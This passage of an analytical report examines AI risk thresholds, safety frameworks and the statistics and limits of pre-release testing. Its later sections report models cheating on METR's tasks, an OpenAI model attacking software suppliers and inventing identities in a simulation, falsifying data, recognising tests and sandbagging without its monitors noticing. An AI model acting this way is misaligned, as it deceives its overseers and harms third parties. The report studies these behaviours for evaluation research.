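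The limits are much less clear. OpenAI gives no figure for how much help is "meaningful". Its staff decide in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, but the framework doesn't include these scores. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the same group assesses whether they do before the company's leaders make the final decision. Two people could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had met these conditions.

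One dispute was about whether a condition applied. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), safety experts claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had not put in place the required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which the model hadn't demonstrated.

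The wording supports both sides to some extent. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in OpenAI's description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. That list includes protection against misalignment for any large-scale internal use. A company that writes an ambiguous condition and also interprets it will tend to choose the reading that lets it continue. One more sentence could have prevented the argument. The question became more pressing in July because the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days.

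After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model to reach that level. By late October, OpenAI had released another Critical-level model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to outside programmers, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI said Terra kept the protections built for Astra.

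This release doesn't necessarily break the framework, which allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once it has adequate safeguards. But the April 2025 version, still in use in October, sets no standard for safeguards at the Critical level. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. The company therefore had to set the standard at about the time it needed to meet it, which is risky because the people setting it already know what their model and its safeguards can do.

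### The EU Code of Practice and acceptable risk

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the approach used in aviation. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues report that the Code requires risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for changes in the danger, such as a model becoming more capable after the tests. It must also allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to bring out the model's full ability, and for people getting around the safeguards or switching them off.

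This is a good list, since a company that considers only the statistical error in its tests would miss most of it. But the Code lets companies express risk either as a probability and a sum of money or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Labels make a safety margin harder to check, because it is difficult to say how far "moderate" should be from "critical", whereas a result of 0.5% is easy to compare with a limit of 1%.

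OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Code and a Californian law. Its risk areas are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, at thousands of deaths, so the company uses two definitions of severe harm for the same models.

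If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It must also record why the risk is acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. As an example of a safety margin, the company describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is the right burden of proof for capabilities, because an inconclusive test leads to more protection. However, OpenAI's account of accepting risk doesn't state the probability at which a risk of 50 deaths would become unacceptable, so outsiders can't use the procedure to predict the company's decision.

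### How developers' frameworks scored

OpenAI is not unusual in this. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

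The table gives the overall scores and those for analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes setting limits.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
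| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from its competitors would score 54% overall, three times the median. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas, so companies can't fix this weakness simply by copying one another.

No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. xAI came fairly close on severity, with a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it set no threshold for loss of control. Meta described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind linked its "critical capability levels" to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining that phrase. It called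 its levels for misalignment exploratory and set no explicit acceptance criteria for them.

Limits for safeguards were also vague. Stelling and colleagues looked for statements such as "attackers must succeed in less than 1% of attempts" and scored no company above 10% on this criterion. Anthropic had one of the better descriptions in words. Its ASL-3 safeguards had to make it highly unlikely that people with realistic access and resources could consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It had not yet defined the equivalent for ASL-4, the next level up. Anthropic's scores are for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

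Commitments to stop were a little stronger. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each scored 50% for a policy of halting if they could not achieve the necessary protection, and most of the others scored 25% or less. The companies did best on procedures, with 10 of the 12 scoring at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. However, few companies can state what result would decide the matter.

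The researchers scored the frameworks without examining what the companies do, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold set far too high. The criteria come from an earlier paper by some of the same people, who favour the methods of older high-risk industries, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The exact ranking therefore deserves little weight. The absence of numerical limits is a more reliable finding, because anyone can check it by reading the documents.

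### Moving baselines and combined risks

Ziosi and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the SaferAI assessment, find two further problems that better wording wouldn't fix. One is that developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds compared with a baseline. Developers choose different baselines, such as a world without AI, their own previous model or a competitor's model.

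The choice of baseline can matter more than the limit. In the worked example, a model is allowed to multiply attackers' chances of success by up to 1.5. If the company compares each new model with its predecessor, five releases in a row could each pass at exactly 1.5. Together they would multiply the original chance by about 7.6, and the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.02 to 0.15 a year, although society had accepted only 0.03.

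Comparisons with competitors can have the same effect across an industry. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It may do so only if it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keeps its own protection stronger than the competitor's. These conditions should slow a decline in standards, but they set no fixed minimum. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause. The argument for such clauses is that one company's caution achieves little if attackers can use another company's model. This is often true, but the clauses let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

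The other problem is that developers have no rule for adding risks together. They normally assess biological, cyber and other dangers one at a time. Suppose a company accepts no more than 0.01 expected disasters a year from each of four dangers, and its model is estimated at 0.009 for each. The model meets every limit, but the total is 0.036 expected disasters a year. Companies' frameworks usually don't set a limit on the total, which they would need to decide whether 0.036 is acceptable.

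Older industries have several methods for combining risks. Analysts can add up the risks, giving more weight to the worst, or allow one risk to rise if others fall by at least as much. Both methods assume that the risks are comparable, but deaths from a weapon, financial losses from hacking and damage to public trust are hard to measure on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues don't propose a solution, and they even leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

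Risks can also make one another worse. OpenAI acknowledges that a model with high cyber ability and long-range autonomy might get past the company's own monitoring, which could undermine its control of every other danger. Adding up the risks separately would then underestimate the total. A first step, which wouldn't need a common scale for the risks, would be to require a separate review whenever a model comes close to several limits at once, or to one whose breach could weaken the safeguards against other dangers.

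### Whether the limits should be numbers

The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody has the data to support them. For example, there is no relevant history from which to estimate the probability of humans losing control of advanced AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, particularly when it is used to compare different types of danger. Some harms, such as discrimination, may not fit a numerical scale at all. A company could also choose convenient inputs. In the worked example, it could raise the permitted multiplier from 1.5 to 6 by moving one estimate within a plausible range.

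The opposite complaint is that vague limits permit almost anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes from the 2025 version's treatment of the level of assurance that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Stelling and colleagues add that every company accepts some risk, whether or not it writes down how much. A written figure lets outsiders debate it and notice if the company later relaxes it.

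Much of this disagreement can be resolved by separating the limit on risk from the estimate of a model's risk. Setting a limit of 0.01 additional attacks a year requires no data, because the limit is the amount of harm people are willing to accept. Data are needed to estimate whether a particular model stays below it. Poor data are therefore a strong reason to distrust a claim that a model meets the limit, but little reason to go without one.

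Aviation has a similar problem, because nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years). Risk analysts in aviation and industries like it instead work out how failures of individual parts could combine, and they have decades of accidents to learn from. AI developers have much less experience of this kind, and they usually can't trace a model's failure to a part with a known failure rate. If they adopted a limit of one in a billion now, they could not show that any frontier model met it.

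For now, the most sensible arrangement is probably to set a numerical limit for the harm, have the company estimate the harm as a range, and require it to compare the pessimistic end of that range with the limit. This would hold back some safe models. Companies could reduce that number by paying for better evidence, which would give them a reason to do the expensive studies they now run only occasionally. For harms that are hard to measure, a written description of an unacceptable outcome is better than a word such as "severe", because people can at least recognise the outcome when they see it.

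The case for numerical limits is much stronger for safeguard tests. Testers can already count how often attackers get past the safeguards, and a company can set a limit on that rate without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. There seems to be no good reason for the published frameworks to leave out all such limits.

### Who should set them

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and aircraft manufacturers have to meet it. AI developers have mostly chosen their own limits, as the Seoul commitments allowed. Stelling and colleagues found almost no evidence that developers sought outside guidance or public opinion on how much risk to accept.

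Developers have some good arguments for continuing to set their own release requirements. They know their models best and can change a threshold in weeks if a new danger appears, while detailed test scores fixed in law might be out of date within a year. But a company that sets its own limit gains the revenue from a launch while the public bears much of the risk. It also has to worry about competitors with looser limits, so even a company that wants to be strict has reason to prefer a common standard.

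After OpenAI's pause in September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to prioritise whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour. They suggest perplexity, among other tests, as a shared measure of ability.

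Common thresholds would reduce the pressure on companies to match their least careful competitor. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be a crude basis for them. A model can predict text very well without being much use to a poisoner, and a small specialised model might be more useful to one despite predicting text less well. Shared capability thresholds would also leave open how much harm is acceptable, and companies have no obvious authority to decide that for everyone else by agreeing among themselves. Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals to involve the public, for example through panels that represent different groups.

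The worked example suggests a way to divide the job of setting a release requirement. The developer is best placed to measure how much its model multiplies an attacker's chances. Intelligence services probably know more than the developer about how many groups are planning attacks and how often they succeed. The accepted increase of 0.01 is a choice about other people's safety, and the developer has no special knowledge that entitles it to make that choice alone.

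## What a passed test shows

Testers have to judge from a limited number of trials whether a model meets a release requirement. The trials are direct evidence only about the model version, tasks and tools they used. To conclude that the model meets the requirement, testers have to assume that other tasks, more skilled attackers and later tools would not have changed the result, and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

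### The assumptions behind a pass

Most tests for dangerous capabilities follow a pattern that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes. Testers list the ways a model could cause harm, design a safer task to stand in for each one, and try hard to get the model to do those tasks. If it can't, they infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify three main assumptions in this inference. The first is that the testers have thought of every relevant way to cause harm. The second is that any model able to cause the real harm can also do the stand-in task, because otherwise a model could fail the task and still cause the harm by another route. The third is that the testers have brought out the model's full ability.

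These assumptions are easier to defend for misuse than for a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, testers have to match the ingenuity of human attackers, which is difficult but possible with the right experts. A model acting on its own might find a route that no human would think of, or deliberately do badly in the tests. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions for such a model.

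The paper proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify them to outside experts. It also proposes that development of a high-risk system stop if the justifications are inadequate. A list of assumptions takes a few pages and helps readers even if nothing else changes. The stopping rule might have halted frontier development as soon as it took effect, since, according to the paper, developers could not justify many of the assumptions. Someone who thinks the danger is remote will reject the stopping rule but has little reason to object to publishing the list.

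Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests are worth running even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, but that developers should not then use the results to claim that a system is safe.

### How much a run of clean trials proves

One assumption that *Declare and Justify* leaves out is that the result was not luck. If a safeguard fails in a fraction p of attacks, the probability that it holds in all of n independent attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n attacks. For more than about 30 attacks, this bound is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Ruling out a 1% failure rate in the earlier nerve agent example therefore took about 300 attacks without a failure.

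The table shows which failure rates different numbers of clean trials can rule out. The last column gives the chance that a good safeguard, one that fails on average once in 1,000 attacks, would get through the test without a failure.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million attacks at that rate | Chance that a good safeguard passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 97% |
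| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |

A test that allows no failures becomes harder to pass as the number of trials grows. With 300 trials, a safeguard that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Testers can allow a few failures and still meet the 1% limit if they use a larger sample and set the number of allowed failures beforehand.

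Repeated retesting can let a faulty safeguard pass by luck. A safeguard that fails in 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If a developer attempts ten repairs that make no difference and tests each version this way, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If a release requirement allows repair and retesting, the developer should therefore have to run more trials after each failed attempt or provide evidence that the repair fixed the cause.

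The formula also assumes the trials are independent. If testers write 30 attacks and run each ten times, they have 300 results but possibly only 30 independent ones. If repeats of the same attack always gave the same result, the true upper bound would be near 10%.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, show how uncertain results from small samples are. Testers use a "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

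The apparent doubling in success rate could be due to chance. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 7–65% for the earlier version and 26–88% for the later one. If both versions had the same true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. To distinguish reliably between true rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each version. It allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so this could take up to 4.2 billion tokens for each version.

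The newer version is probably better, but the main evidence for this is its result on a second range, Cooling Tower. It finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before.

Small samples are much less of a problem when the question is whether a model can do something at all. Three complete attacks prove that the earlier version could take over this network. The first success alone would have shown that it failed a requirement such as "the model cannot complete the range". But three successes in ten attempts would be too little evidence to tell whether it met a requirement such as "the model completes the range less than half the time".

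### Stand-in tasks and the real harm

AISI's ranges are easier than most real targets in some respects. They have no staff or software defending the network, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

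A model's failure on a range can also mislead. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, which imitates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. The newer checkpoint finished the range the following month, which justified the warning. A developer that had treated the April failure as a passed safety test would have relied on the model's trouble with office computers, which had little to do with the danger to industrial equipment.

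OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a sharper example because two tests of a similar tendency gave very different results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and planted a second flag in nearby systems that the model had no permission to attack. A well-behaved model should leave this "honeypot" alone however often it fails at the real task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gave the figures as 48% and 0% and presented them as evidence that Astra was its most aligned model.

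AISI tested Astra in a different simulation, where the hacking task was again very difficult but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked the suppliers of open-source software the target relied on. It wrote malicious code for other people's projects, and in some cases invented identities to win their developers' trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs.

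All three results can be correct. OpenAI's test covered two planted services, which Astra left alone. The test did not cover software suppliers, so it could not reveal that route. The thirtyfold drop after a change of wording also shows that how often a model goes out of bounds depends on the instructions it receives. A release requirement would therefore have to specify those instructions, and preferably include some as carelessly worded as those real users write.

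On 9 September, six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations to explain that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Weak elicitation and later growth

Testers can miss an ability by giving the model too few tokens to work with. AISI limits each task in its main set of cyber exercises to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt as well. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. The limit is reasonable for tracking a trend but poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release, since an attacker will spend as much as the attack is worth. Even at 100 million tokens, performance on AISI's cyber ranges was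 still rising.

The same gap can open after release because of the new tools and methods that make retesting necessary, or because falling prices let an attacker buy more attempts.

A model sometimes changes after testing but before release. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, some published cyber scores for Mythos Preview came from an early internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version given to Anthropic's partners was much stronger. The early scores therefore don't describe the model that the partners used.

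A safety margin can cover some later growth, but its size depends on a forecast, and recent forecasts have been poor. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Barnett and Thiergart identified accurate forecasting as a separate assumption. Developers who plan to stop when a model shows an early warning sign also have to assume that enough time will pass between the sign and the danger, and nobody has a method for predicting how long that will be.

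### A laboratory trial with novices

Small samples, stand-in tasks and elicitation were all problems in the largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

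Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

This result leaves open whether AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was much harder than they expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

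Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The factor of 1.5 in the earlier worked example applied to a whole attack, not to a single task.) The data are therefore compatible both with AI slightly reducing a beginner's chances and with AI more than doubling them.

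Whether this counts as a pass depends on the burden of proof. The model passes if a company may release it unless someone shows that it helps novices, but not if the company has to show that it does not double a novice's chances, because the interval extends well above 2.

The other assumptions are also weak. The researchers made the task easier than a real attack by simplifying some of the work and supplying equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants may not have got the best out of the models. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine, although the heaviest users did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, and the models in it are now more than a year old.

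The trial is still better evidence of what beginners could do in mid-2025 than a benchmark score is. Models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, and people who knew only those scores would probably have expected a larger effect than the trial found. A group of experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

### Scoring a model that cheats

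Testers could not agree on a single way to count GPT-5.6 Sol's successes, unlike in the Hong trial, where everyone could agree on whether a participant had produced a virus. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

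GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it revealed the secret tests used for marking by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
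| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated depends on a guess about what it would have done otherwise. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could have, or that the skill needed to cheat is just as worrying. Leaving these runs out is not neutral either, because doing so removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

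METR treated none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgement may well be right, but the test METR had planned to use did not decide the question. If a company had set a limit of 40 hours without a rule for handling cheating, it could have declared either a pass or a failure from the same runs.

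METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and a more serious problem would probably have come to light too. METR added that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. Testers therefore can't tell whether a clean record reflects good behavior or undetected misbehavior unless they have another way to check that the monitoring still works.

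### Models that recognise tests

A larger sample reduces the error due to chance, but not the error that arises if a model behaves differently when tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, ran Astra 10,000 times in a simulated research job. Astra falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Allowing only for chance, Astra's rate in this test is between about 0.10% and 0.27%. Yet Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest.

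Evidence that models' awareness of being tested can affect their behavior has accumulated since 2025. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes two experiments. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, edited models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal representation of being in a test, which changed how safely the models behaved. The size and direction of this second effect varied between models.

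Models have since become better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests and which came from real users. A model's score is how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

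This experiment measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, and they probably do so less often unprompted. The real conversations it used came from public collections and may differ from a company's actual traffic.

Counting how often a model mentions a test has the opposite weakness, because it can miss tests that the model notices but doesn't mention. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internals are open to researchers and found in each an internal signal that distinguished test questions from ordinary ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) also found low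 rates of stated recognition, below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates. Both results are compatible with models noticing tests more often than they mention them.

The argument against alarm is that a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added and removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models and found small effects at most. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it vary independently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it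 and acting on it. The evidence as a whole suggests that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and that testers can't tell beforehand which models will or by how much.

Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe, because it may act recklessly if it believes that nothing in a simulation is real. Astra often considered the possibility that it was in a simulation during AISI's supply-chain test, so its 12% could overstate what it would do on the real internet. But in Anthropic's incidents, models mostly mistook real organisations' systems for part of an exercise, so a tendency to attack whatever looks simulated is dangerous in itself.

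Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a particular threat to capability tests, where a low score counts as a pass. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, the model did so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably not catch Astra sandbagging covertly. Transformer also quoted one of the company's monitoring researchers as "very worried" that the model was already doing so on some safety tasks. His worry doesn't prove that it was, and OpenAI's own evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. Sandbagging would matter a great deal for a model that a company wanted to rate below a threshold, but less for Astra's cyber rating, which OpenAI had already set at its highest level.

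### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to alter a model's internal activity during a test so that it behaves as if it were in real use. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to remove most of the difference. They could check the result because they had trained in the difference themselves. Testers don't know how a frontier model would behave in real use, so they can't easily check that the adjustment worked. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers have and outside testers usually lack. Too strong an adjustment can damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that one of their models returned empty answers at some settings.

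As an alternative, OpenAI built a test from real work. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had done with Codex, its programming tool, and kept each conversation up to the last step. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new ending, while another AI model imitated the software tools. A monitor then checked the endings for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

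The imitation was good but not perfect. When a judge model was asked to pick the real record from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests, but the rate in the original records was only 0.76%. This approach requires a lot of computing power and a large store of real conversations, which usually only the developer has. It also covers only what people have already asked models to do, so it is poorly suited to testing for rare attacks or new uses.

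Measuring a model's recognition of tests takes much less effort. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a recognition score next to each safety result, and that any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) take it into account. Their method works through an ordinary connection to the model, so outside testers can use it. The score helps readers judge how far to trust a result, but it doesn't improve the result. Sometimes the right response is to withhold a verdict. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

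Reading a model's reasoning also takes fairly few resources and has caught many problems, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote. Fixing the problems with stand-in tasks and elicitation mainly takes money and time. AISI is building ranges with active defenders, and larger trials like Hong's would need several hundred volunteers and months of laboratory work, by the end of which the company may have replaced the model.

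### Conclusions that tests support well

Tests are most reliable when they show that a model can do something dangerous. A model that takes over a simulated network has the skills to do so, even if the sample was small or the model recognized that it was being tested. Faults found in testing are equally real, and developers can often fix them before release.

Comparisons are also fairly dependable when both models face the same tasks. The difference between Astra's 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol's 73 is too large to be luck. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is good evidence that Astra would cause fewer serious problems than GPT-5.6 Sol in that type of work, but it doesn't establish that Astra would cause few enough. At a rate of 34 in 54,218, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

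Claims that a model is safe because it lacks an ability are strongest when the test result is far below the limit. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond its predecessor for automating AI research or copying itself without permission. Because even the top of the interval was low, that conclusion could hold even if the test had a sizeable error. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end was 40 hours under METR's strictest scoring, and an error of the same proportion would matter much more.

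## Testing by outside bodies before release

OpenAI's honeypot test found no cases of Astra going out of bounds, but AISI, testing separately, found that the model would sometimes attack the suppliers of open-source software. Outside testers are valuable partly because they try things that the developer's staff didn't think of, and because they don't profit from the launch. But they depend on the developer for access to the model, time to test it and most of their information, and neither the British nor the American government's testers can stop a release.

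### What an outside test needs

A tester who has only the public version of a model learns mostly how well its safeguards work. To measure what the model can do, testers need a version with reduced safeguards, and to judge the launch, they need the version that will launch. ARC never had the final version of GPT-4. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates of o3, a 2025 model.

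Testers also need time to investigate unexpected results. AISI's full sequence of tests takes about a month or more, so a team with one week has to choose between checking a worrying result and testing for the other dangers.

Information about training helps outside testers decide where to look. For instance, if they know a developer rewarded a model for passing automatic checks, they can look for cheating on those checks. METR argued in October 2026 that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

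Testers need freedom to publish. Without it, they can't correct a developer that quotes only their reassuring findings. Developers have good reasons to keep some information confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators the confidential material and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

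An outside test usually gives the developer a finding about one ability or one type of behaviour. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams applying their own methods to reach "a claim or assessment". For GPT-5, these teams examined long autonomous work, deception, the planning of laboratory work, and hacking. Their findings supplement OpenAI's own tests under its safety framework, and OpenAI still decides what result would be bad enough to matter.

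### CAISI's agreements

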